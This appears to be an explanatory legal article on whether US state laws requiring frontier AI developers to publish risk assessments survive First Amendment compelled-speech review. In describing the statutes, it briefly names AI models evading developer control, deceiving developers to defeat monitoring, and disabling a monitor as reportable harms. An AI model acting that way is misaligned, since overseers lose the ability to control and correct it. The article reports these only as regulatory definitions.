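# Compelled-speech limits on laws requiring AI companies to disclose risk judgments

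## What do US laws make AI companies say about risk, and why does the First Amendment apply?

Compelled speech is speech that the government requires a person or company to make, such as the warning on a cigarette packet or a nutrition label. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, limits what speech the government can require, and courts have spent about eighty years working out where that limit falls. The limit became relevant to AI in 2025 and 2026, when California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety plans, summarize their tests and report on the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster.

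Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. Its staff have tested whether the model helps a novice plan the production of a dangerous pathogen, and it scored higher than the previous model. They conclude that, even with the safeguards they have added, there is a small but real chance that someone will use the model to kill a large number of people. If the company is big enough, California law requires it to publish a summary of that assessment, including the result, by the time it releases the model. The company may not want to, perhaps because its experts disagree about the estimate, its managers think catastrophic AI risk is speculative, or its lawyers expect someone to cite the summary in a lawsuit. Can the state still require the company to publish it?

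A single summary can contain several kinds of statement, and the differences between them matter. The model's release date is a record. A test score is a measurement, which another laboratory could in principle repeat. A description of the safeguards the company will apply is a plan. The conclusion that a real chance of mass death remains is a risk judgment, meaning a statement that goes beyond records and measurements and depends on the speaker's own estimate or evaluation of a danger. The statutes don't sort their duties into these categories, but Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, advise legislators in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* to aim public disclosure duties at "eliciting facts rather than judgments".

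### Why a duty to speak counts as a limit on speech

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make pupils salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. The children in the case were Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbade the salute, but the Court based its decision on freedom of speech rather than religion. The Court applied the same principle in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), after New Hampshire prosecuted George Maynard for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his license plate. It held that the freedom to speak includes the freedom not to speak, and that the state could not use Maynard's car to carry its message.

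*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988) is closer to AI disclosure than those cases, which were about creeds, because it was about a number. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their collections over the previous year had gone to charity. The Court struck down the rule even though the figure was accurate and plainly relevant to donors. It reasoned that making speakers add something they would have left out changes what they say, so the rule regulates the content of speech much as a ban would. A fundraiser who has to open with an unflattering percentage may never get to explain it. The Court also pointed out that the state could publish the figures itself.

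The First Amendment applies even when a law requires companies to disclose only facts, but such a law may face a much more lenient test. Courts choose among three tests, and the most lenient is for factual disclosures in commercial speech, which is speech tied closely enough to a sale or other economic transaction to receive weaker protection.

Companies have this right, as individuals do. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court protected corporate spending on a referendum campaign. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), it held that California could not make a utility put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products. A disclosure law therefore has to pass one of the First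 Amendment tests if someone challenges it.

### Preliminary injunctions and facial challenges

A company can usually sue as soon as a law credibly threatens it, without first breaking the law and waiting for a fine. It will often begin by asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the lawsuit proceeds. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that no later remedy could undo, and whether the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an order. In speech cases, the company's likelihood of winning tends to decide the matter, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm.

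When ruling on a preliminary injunction, a judge predicts how the case will turn out from a limited record. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sought such an injunction against AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 but cautioned, in words that Sokhansanj and Arnold quote, that the company could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

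Companies often bring these suits as facial challenges, which claim that a law is invalid in general rather than as applied to one party. A facial challenge can win broader relief but is harder to prove. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court instructed lower courts to first work out the full range of a law's applications, then ask whether the unconstitutional ones are substantial compared with the constitutional ones. That could be laborious for an AI statute, because the same subdivision may require a company to post a release date and to summarize its opinion about the danger of a biological attack, and the same duty may apply to companies with very different products and test results.

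### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it has applied since January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before and then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 calls the bill "very light-touch" and describes it as using transparency to ensure safety. The First Amendment matters so much here because most of SB 53's requirements are for developers to write something down and show it to someone. The law doesn't license models or set a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

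In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The word "objective" doesn't quite fit some of the duties that the bill goes on to impose.

The Act covers two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Nearly all the duties that concern risk fall on large frontier developers.

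Everything then turns on the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
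- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from combinations of the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

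The numbers set the size of the harm but not how likely it must be. The text doesn't specify whether a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance is "material", and no test of a model can settle that, so someone at the company has to judge. The exclusions require similar judgments, since staff must compare what a model tells a would-be attacker with what a determined person could have found elsewhere.

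#### The published framework

A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which it states how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters:

- drawing on national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
- applying mitigations;
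- reviewing those assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- using outside evaluators;
- updating the framework;
- securing the weights of unreleased models (the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves) against theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to safety incidents;
- governing itself so that all this really happens;
- managing the risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

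This is mainly a plan, but an enforceable one, because a developer that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation. The Act sets no minimum for how strict the thresholds must be. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The justification is closer to a judgment than to a plan, since the developer has to defend the change in public.

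#### The transparency report and its risk summaries

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs to include only its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. These items are records, except possibly the intended uses, which state a purpose.

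A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The assessment is a judgment, and summarizing it is the duty in the opening example. The results will usually mix measurements with judgments, and the last two items are records of what happened. A developer can include all of this in a larger document such as a system card, the technical report that many AI companies already issue with a new model.

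The Act makes a company state a risk judgment through three linked duties, none of which requires it to declare its model dangerous. The company must have a framework that includes thresholds, follow that framework by carrying out the assessments it committed to there, and publish summaries of those assessments and their results. The state chooses and defines the subject, catastrophic risk, but leaves the thresholds, method, conclusions and wording to the company. A defender of the law would stress that the company reports only its own conclusions, reached by standards it chose. A challenger would answer that the state has required the company to form an opinion on a subject the state picked, and then to publish it.

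#### Confidential reports to the state

Two further duties involve the California Office of Emergency Services rather than the public. Under one, a large developer must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, which may never go on sale. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The summaries also contain risk judgments, but the Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

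Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents. The Act lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
- outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat monitoring or controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

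The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. Most of this is a record of what happened, but the fourth kind of incident is less clear-cut. Even if a log shows that a model disabled a monitor, the company must judge whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" before it knows whether it has to report at all. These reports are also exempt from the public records law. From January 2027, the Office will publish a yearly summary with the companies' identities removed.

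#### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It may not redact an assessment just because the assessment is embarrassing or its own staff dispute it.

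The Act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, which seems to allow for honest, reasonable estimates that turn out to be wrong. The ban restricts speech rather than compelling it, and it applies to blog posts and interviews as well as required reports. But because it covers required reports, a company that must summarize its risk assessment can't meet that requirement with reassurances its own staff don't believe.

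Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the Act but face no civil penalty for violating them.

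The same part of the statute protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to notify those employees of their rights, which is a routine form of compelled speech. It also contains a severability clause, under which the rest of the law should stand if one part is invalid, as long as the rest can take effect without that part. A court could therefore strike down the requirement for risk summaries and leave the requirement for incident reports in place.

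### New York and Illinois

New York passed its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and then rewrote it to resemble California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, she announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it. She complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

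Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It was the third such state law. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it goes significantly further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit.

All three statutes use the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same computing threshold and the same $500 million threshold. As of early December 2026, only California's is in force. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, though many of the Illinois obligations begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

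| Duty | What the company must supply | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Plan | Since January 2026 | From January 2027, "in detail" | From January 2028 |
| Basic transparency report | Record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published risk-assessment summaries | Judgment, with some measurements and records | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
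| Summaries of risk from internal use | Judgment | Quarterly, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state accepts | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Incident reports | Record, plus a judgment that the event qualifies | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Ownership and contact statement | Record | No | Every two years | Every year |
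| Outside audit of compliance | The auditor's judgment | No | No | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Highest civil penalty for large developers | – | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Some differences in wording affect how much a company has to say. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" the ten matters. The amended New York text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York also gives developers less time to report an incident than California does, and that time can start sooner, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company may therefore have to report while it is still arguing internally about what happened, which makes the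 report somewhat more a judgment and less a factual record. Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief trigger.

New York puts a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge of administering the law and lets it write rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would serve safety and transparency, and the statute gives information about the aftermath of an incident as one example. The full list of what developers must publish is therefore not yet known. A large developer also cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a purely factual disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts, and paying a share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

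Like California, New York exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public records law. The exemption for the assessments refers to section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422, an error probably left over from California's numbering. The bill has its own severability clause. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), confirms the starting date of January 1, 2027.

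The audit is the new element in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the framework and transparency duties. The two may have no financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the outcome, though the company still chooses its auditor and pays the fee. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, under whatever security restrictions the developer needs to protect its secrets. It then writes a report that covers:

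- whether the company has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- the quality of the company's internal controls;
- the method of the audit, the people who carried it out and their conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must post a redacted copy on its website with a high-level summary of the findings.

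This arrangement is unusual for compelled speech. California and New York require a developer to publish its own conclusions, but Illinois will also require it to publish an auditor's conclusions about it, including criticism it may disagree with. The audit is narrower than the risk summaries because the auditor examines whether the company followed the statute and its own framework, and isn't asked to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Even so, "substantially complied" and "material deviations" are evaluative terms.

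Illinois seems to require transparency reports from January 2027, when the Act takes effect, because the text sets no later date for them. But the risk summaries in those reports cover assessments that the developer made under its framework, and Illinois doesn't require a framework until a year later. This gap may not matter much in practice, because a large developer that does business in California already needs a framework there.

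### Bills in Congress

A federal law could displace much of this state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and several proposals in Congress would override state AI laws. A federal disclosure requirement would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits Congress as well as the states.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act is the bill closest to an ordinary product disclosure, and it would mostly require developers to hand over records. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to set transparency requirements for training data. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, developers would have to disclose where the data came from, how they trained the model and whether they collect data from users.

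In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). As in Illinois, an audit would produce an outsider's judgment. The draft would also bar states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

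Restrepo (2026) argues in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that another House bill, H.R. 9925 or the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the measures before the House would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, a mix of records and judgments much like that in the state laws.

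In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care and a power to block a release regulate what a company does. They involve compelled speech only to the extent that the company must also give the government records, test results or risk assessments to act on.

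## Which test does a court apply to a disclosure law?

A judge ruling on any of these laws, state or federal, has to decide how much justification to demand for it. The choice among the three tests often settles the case. When a law makes a company tell the public something, the judge usually works through these steps:

1. Decide whether the required speech is commercial. If it isn't, the law faces strict scrutiny, under which it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws survive.
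2. If the speech is commercial, decide whether the law requires only purely factual and uncontroversial information. If so, most courts apply Zauderer review, which asks for little more than a sensible reason and a bearable burden.
3. If the speech is commercial but the law doesn't qualify for Zauderer review, apply intermediate scrutiny, also known as the Central Hudson test.

Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judge Lucy Koh (2025) called this approach "fairly well-settled" for duties to speak directly to the public, but less clear for duties to file reports with an agency. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, and its rulings bind the federal trial judges who would hear a challenge to SB 53.

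Courts also sometimes leave the choice of test undecided. The *Stolfi* court did not decide whether Zauderer review applied to the Oregon law, because the law passed intermediate scrutiny and so would also have passed the easier test.

### What counts as commercial speech

The narrowest definition of commercial speech comes from *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), which described it as speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction". In that case, the Supreme Court first held that the First Amendment protects purely commercial speech. It struck down Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising drug prices, largely because customers benefit from knowing prices. An advertisement offering aspirin at four dollars a bottle fits the definition, but a list of aspirin's side effects doesn't, at least on its own, because it doesn't propose a sale.

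*Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) added three factors for harder cases. A contraceptive maker wanted to mail pamphlets that promoted its products but also discussed venereal disease and family planning, and a federal law prohibited unsolicited mailings of that kind. The Court asked whether the pamphlets were advertisements, whether they referred to a particular product, and whether the company had an economic motive for sending them. No single factor was enough, but together they made the pamphlets commercial speech. The Court said in a footnote that speech need not have all three features to be commercial. The company won anyway, because the mailing ban failed intermediate scrutiny.

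The Bolger factors are hard to apply to compulsory speech. A company that publishes a report only because the law requires it isn't advertising or trying to sell anything. The Ninth Circuit has therefore also treated speech as commercial when it communicates the terms of "an actual or potential" transaction. For example, it has applied commercial speech doctrine to a rule requiring landlords to give tenants the contact details of tenants' rights groups before negotiating a buyout.

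Koh relied on this broader definition in *Stolfi*. Oregon requires drug makers to file a report when the price of a drug costing at least $100 a month rises by 10% or more in a year. The report covers prices, costs, sales, profit and "the factors that contributed to the price increase", and the state posts most of it online. The court held that the whole report was commercial speech, because it gave buyers economic information about a specific product and would mean little apart from the sale of that product.

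Judge Carlos Bea dissented from that part of the ruling. He asked whether someone buying a Ford pickup would expect the dealer to explain every factor behind its price, including management's guesses about competitors and tariffs. Koh answered that businesses often explain their prices, as restaurants did when they printed notices about an egg surcharge. Oregon had also told the court that it would accept a list as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return".

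PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), PhRMA argues that weaker protection for commercial speech is acceptable only because the category is small. If any "product-specific" report counts as commercial, it argues, a state could make a company explain almost any business decision. xAI (2026) filed a supporting brief arguing that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle.

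Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit defending California's training-data law against xAI, argues for the broad definition of commercial speech. It notes that the Supreme Court has written only that commercial speech is "usually defined" as a proposal to make a transaction, which leaves room for other kinds. It also notes that a tobacco seller has no economic motive to mention disease, so hardly any compulsory warning would count as commercial speech if such speech had to serve the speaker's interest.

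A defender of the narrow definition could reply that a warning on a cigarette packet is part of a proposal to sell because it appears on the product, whereas a report on a website stands alone. Courts using the narrow definition could therefore apply the lenient tests to ordinary labels and strict scrutiny to free-standing reports. Koh thought that result perverse because a company would have more protection against having to file one annual report than against having to put the same facts in every television advertisement. She seems right that the advertising requirement would be more burdensome, but that doesn't show that the report proposes a sale.

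The Supreme Court may decide which test applies. On June 22, 2026, it invited the federal government to comment on PhRMA's petition (Scherer 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*). Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*, reads the invitation as a sign that the justices are considering the case. He works for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the Oregon law. Oregon argues in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit applied settled law and that the appeals courts don't disagree.

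Even information about money can lose its commercial character when the law requires people to include it in fully protected speech. In *Riley*, the fundraising case, North Carolina argued that the percentage fundraisers had to announce was merely commercial speech. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that this was true of the figure on its own. But the state required fundraisers to announce it during a charitable appeal, which is fully protected, so the Court refused to separate the two and applied strict scrutiny to the whole.

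### The advertisement behind Zauderer review

The most lenient test comes from a case about newspaper advertisements by Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio. In 1981 he ran one offering to refund the fee of any client convicted of drunk driving. He withdrew it two days later, after the state's disciplinary office warned him that lawyers may not make their fee depend on the outcome of a criminal case. The following spring he placed another advertisement in 36 Ohio newspapers.

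Zauderer's advertisement addressed women who had used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that had left many users with serious infections. A drawing of the device and the question "DID YOU USE THIS IUD?" appeared above the text. In the text, he told readers not to assume it was too late to sue, and he ended with the financial terms: "If there is no recovery, no legal fees are owed by our clients." More than 200 people responded, and Zauderer filed lawsuits for 106 women.

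The advertisement's last sentence was true but incomplete. Lawyers distinguish their fees from the costs of a lawsuit, such as court charges and payments to expert witnesses, and a client who lost might still owe those costs. Ohio required lawyers to disclose this in such advertisements. The disciplinary office charged Zauderer with omitting the disclosure, using an illustration, and giving unsolicited legal advice. The Ohio Supreme Court publicly reprimanded him.

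In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court applied different tests to different charges. It held that Ohio could not punish the drawing, which was accurate, or the advice, which was sound, because the state's reasons were too weak to survive intermediate scrutiny. But it let Ohio punish the omission of the costs, under a test that demanded much less of the state. Six justices joined this part of the opinion, two did not, and one took no part in the case.

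Justice Byron White reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because it informs consumers. That purpose gives little support to an advertiser who wants to tell consumers less, so White called Zauderer's interest in withholding the facts "minimal". He contrasted the compulsory flag salute in *Barnette* with Ohio's rule, which required an advertiser to add accurate information about the terms of his own services and didn't tell anyone what to believe about politics or religion.

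Courts have drawn four conditions from the opinion:

- The required statement must be purely factual, which leaves courts to decide how to treat a company's estimates and evaluations.
- It must be uncontroversial, a condition that has become much harder to meet since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about pregnancy clinics.
- The requirement must be reasonably related to the government's interest. Ohio didn't have to survey newspaper readers to prove that some would confuse fees with costs, because the Court thought the risk obvious.
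- The requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. A disclosure can be so long or so prominent that it crowds out the advertiser's own message, or makes advertising pointless.

San Francisco lost on the last condition in *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019). The city required advertisements for sugary drinks to carry a warning that they contribute to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. The warning had to have a border and fill at least 20% of the advertisement. Beverage companies and advertisers sought a preliminary injunction, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case en banc, with more than the usual three judges.

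The judges ruled for the companies without deciding whether the warning was factual or uncontroversial. The city had to show that the warning wasn't unduly burdensome, and it failed because the evidence suggested that a warning half the size would be enough. The case shows that Zauderer review is not a formality, though the decision left the city free to try again with a smaller warning.

### The Central Hudson test

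Intermediate scrutiny takes its working form from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which was about a ban on speech rather than a duty to speak. New York's utility regulator had prohibited electric companies from advertising to promote the use of electricity. The Supreme Court assessed the ban in four steps:

1. Ask whether the speech concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading. If it fails on either count, the government may ban it outright.
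2. Ask whether the government's interest is substantial. Saving energy was.
3. Ask whether the rule directly advances that interest. The ban did, because advertising tends to raise demand.
4. Ask whether the rule is more extensive than necessary. The ban was, because it also suppressed advertisements for efficient equipment that would not have increased total energy use.

Later cases loosened the fourth step by requiring a reasonable fit between the rule and its goal rather than the least restrictive rule possible. They also made the third step more concrete by requiring the government to show that the harm is real and that the rule will materially reduce it. The government can show this with studies, examples from elsewhere, history or, sometimes, common sense.

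Courts have disagreed about when common sense can replace evidence that a disclosure law works, as in the case over Oregon's drug-price law. The trial judge struck the law down because the state had no evidence that publishing the reports would lower prices. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Koh explained that the state had never promised lower prices. It wanted buyers to know more when they negotiated with manufacturers, and publishing information about prices and costs plainly does that. The court found a substantial interest in narrowing the gap between what manufacturers know and what private and public buyers know. The state's own purchases strengthened that interest, since it spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on drugs for people in its Medicaid and children's health programs.

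On the fourth step, PhRMA argued mainly that the law covered too few companies because it left out everyone else in the supply chain. Koh replied that the tailoring requirement protects against too much regulation of speech, not too little.

PhRMA objects that if narrowing a gap in someone's information were reason enough for a disclosure law, no such law could ever fail, because they all do that. It relies mainly on *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Vermont had required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. The state didn't claim that the milk was unsafe, only that consumers wanted to know. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and held that consumer interest alone wasn't substantial enough, since otherwise there would be "no end to the information" a state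 could demand.

Koh accepted that consumer curiosity is generally not enough to justify a disclosure law, but distinguished Oregon's purpose as fair bargaining. The difference is real but not large, because a legislature can usually say how consumers will use the information they want. Under *Stolfi*, it seems a plausible account of that use may do much to justify the law.

### Does Zauderer review apply only to deception?

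Ohio's rule corrected an advertisement that could have misled people. Most modern disclosure laws add information rather than correct a misleading statement. A calorie count on a menu, for example, gives diners a fact that the restaurant would otherwise have left out, but the menu wouldn't be misleading without it. Judges have disagreed for decades about whether Zauderer review covers such laws.

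The Supreme Court returned to the test in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010) without resolving this question. A federal law required lawyers who advertised help with debts to state that they were a "debt relief agency" and helped people file for bankruptcy. A law firm asked for intermediate scrutiny. The Court instead applied Zauderer review because the law required only an accurate statement and targeted misleading advertisements, particularly those that promised to make debts disappear without mentioning bankruptcy. The firm complained that the government had no evidence that the firm's own advertisements were misleading, but the Court again thought the danger of deception was too obvious to require a survey.

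Those who would limit the test to deception can point out that the Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules under it only in these two cases, both of which involved misleading advertising. They can also argue that a state may require a correction to a misleading advertisement because this is a milder step than banning the advertisement, which the state may also do. That reasoning doesn't support requiring added facts in an honest advertisement, which the state has no power to ban. On this view, courts should apply intermediate scrutiny when nobody has been misled, and a state with a good reason can still pass it.

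The opposing argument starts from White's reasoning that an advertiser's interest in withholding facts is minimal because of what commercial speech is for. That interest doesn't grow when the state's purpose is health instead of honesty. A second, practical argument is that governments impose thousands of routine disclosure duties, from product labels to accident reports, and many have nothing to do with deception. A court that applied intermediate scrutiny to each would have to ask for evidence for rules that almost nobody regards as a threat to free speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the free-speech institute's brief in the training-data case, supports relaxed review for any law that helps accurate information about products circulate.

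The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that reviews many federal regulations, gave the question its fullest judicial treatment in *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), decided en banc. The department had required labels on cuts of meat to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The meat industry didn't deny that the labels would be accurate, but argued that Zauderer review didn't apply because the government wasn't trying to prevent deception.

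The majority disagreed. It found that White's account of the advertiser's minimal interest applied equally to other purposes, and overruled the court's earlier decisions to the extent that they had limited the test to deception. It also found the government's interest substantial, based on the combination of the long history of country-of-origin labels, consumers' wish to buy American products, and the usefulness of knowing where meat came from during a disease outbreak. It therefore didn't decide whether a lesser interest would be enough.

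Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. He accepted that the government could compel a disclosure for reasons other than preventing deception, but he insisted that its interest be substantial and warned against a "free-wheeling government power" to make companies carry the government's preferred messages. In his view, the labels passed because Congress had a long tradition of supporting American producers with such labels. His position is less favorable to new kinds of disclosure than the majority's, since a new subject has no tradition behind it.

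Five years later, *American Beverage* confirmed that the Ninth Circuit also applies the test beyond deception. San Francisco's purpose was public health, and the judges rejected the argument that this took the warning outside *Zauderer*. Other appeals courts have done much the same:

| Appeals court | Disclosure reviewed under the lenient test | Purpose other than deception |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit | Labels on products containing mercury | Safe disposal |
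| Fourth Circuit | Suicide-prevention pamphlets at gun shops | Public health |
| Fifth Circuit | Companies' reasons for buying back shares | Information for investors |
| Ninth Circuit | Warnings on sugary-drink advertisements | Public health |
| D.C. Circuit | Country-of-origin labels on meat | Consumer choice and food safety |

Courts do not fully agree on when Zauderer review applies. The year after the meat case, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a D.C. Circuit panel confined it to advertising and product labels. In that court, the test can apply to disclosures that serve many purposes, but not to every kind of document, so a report posted on a company's website might not qualify. Courts also disagree about what happens when the test doesn't apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that some judges treat Zauderer review as the normal test for compelled commercial speech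 and Central Hudson as the test for restrictions, while others treat Zauderer review as an exception to Central Hudson. They describe the view that Zauderer review covers only disclosures meant to prevent deception as a minority position.

That position could still gain support. Justice Clarence Thomas has questioned the premise that compelling a business to speak is less serious than silencing it. The Fifth Circuit is also considering a challenge by food and drink companies to a Texas law requiring warnings on foods that contain listed additives. In a brief supporting the companies, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that Zauderer review doesn't apply, partly because a warning designed to discourage a purchase is controversial. If the Fifth Circuit rules against Texas on that ground, it won't need to decide whether Zauderer review is limited to deception.

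### One ingredient list under all three tests

Suppose a state requires cereal makers to print every ingredient on the box, in order of weight, in ordinary type on a side panel. The law is meant to help people with allergies avoid foods that would make them ill. One company sues, saying that its box misleads nobody and that it would rather not disclose its minor ingredients.

The state wins easily under Zauderer review. The list is a factual record of what went into the cereal, and whether the cereal contains barley malt is not part of any public controversy. Knowing the ingredients obviously helps people avoid allergic reactions, so the state doesn't need a study to show it. A small panel also leaves the company plenty of room for its own message. The state's case would be weaker if it required the list to fill half the front of the box, because *American Beverage* would require it to explain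 why a smaller list wouldn't work.

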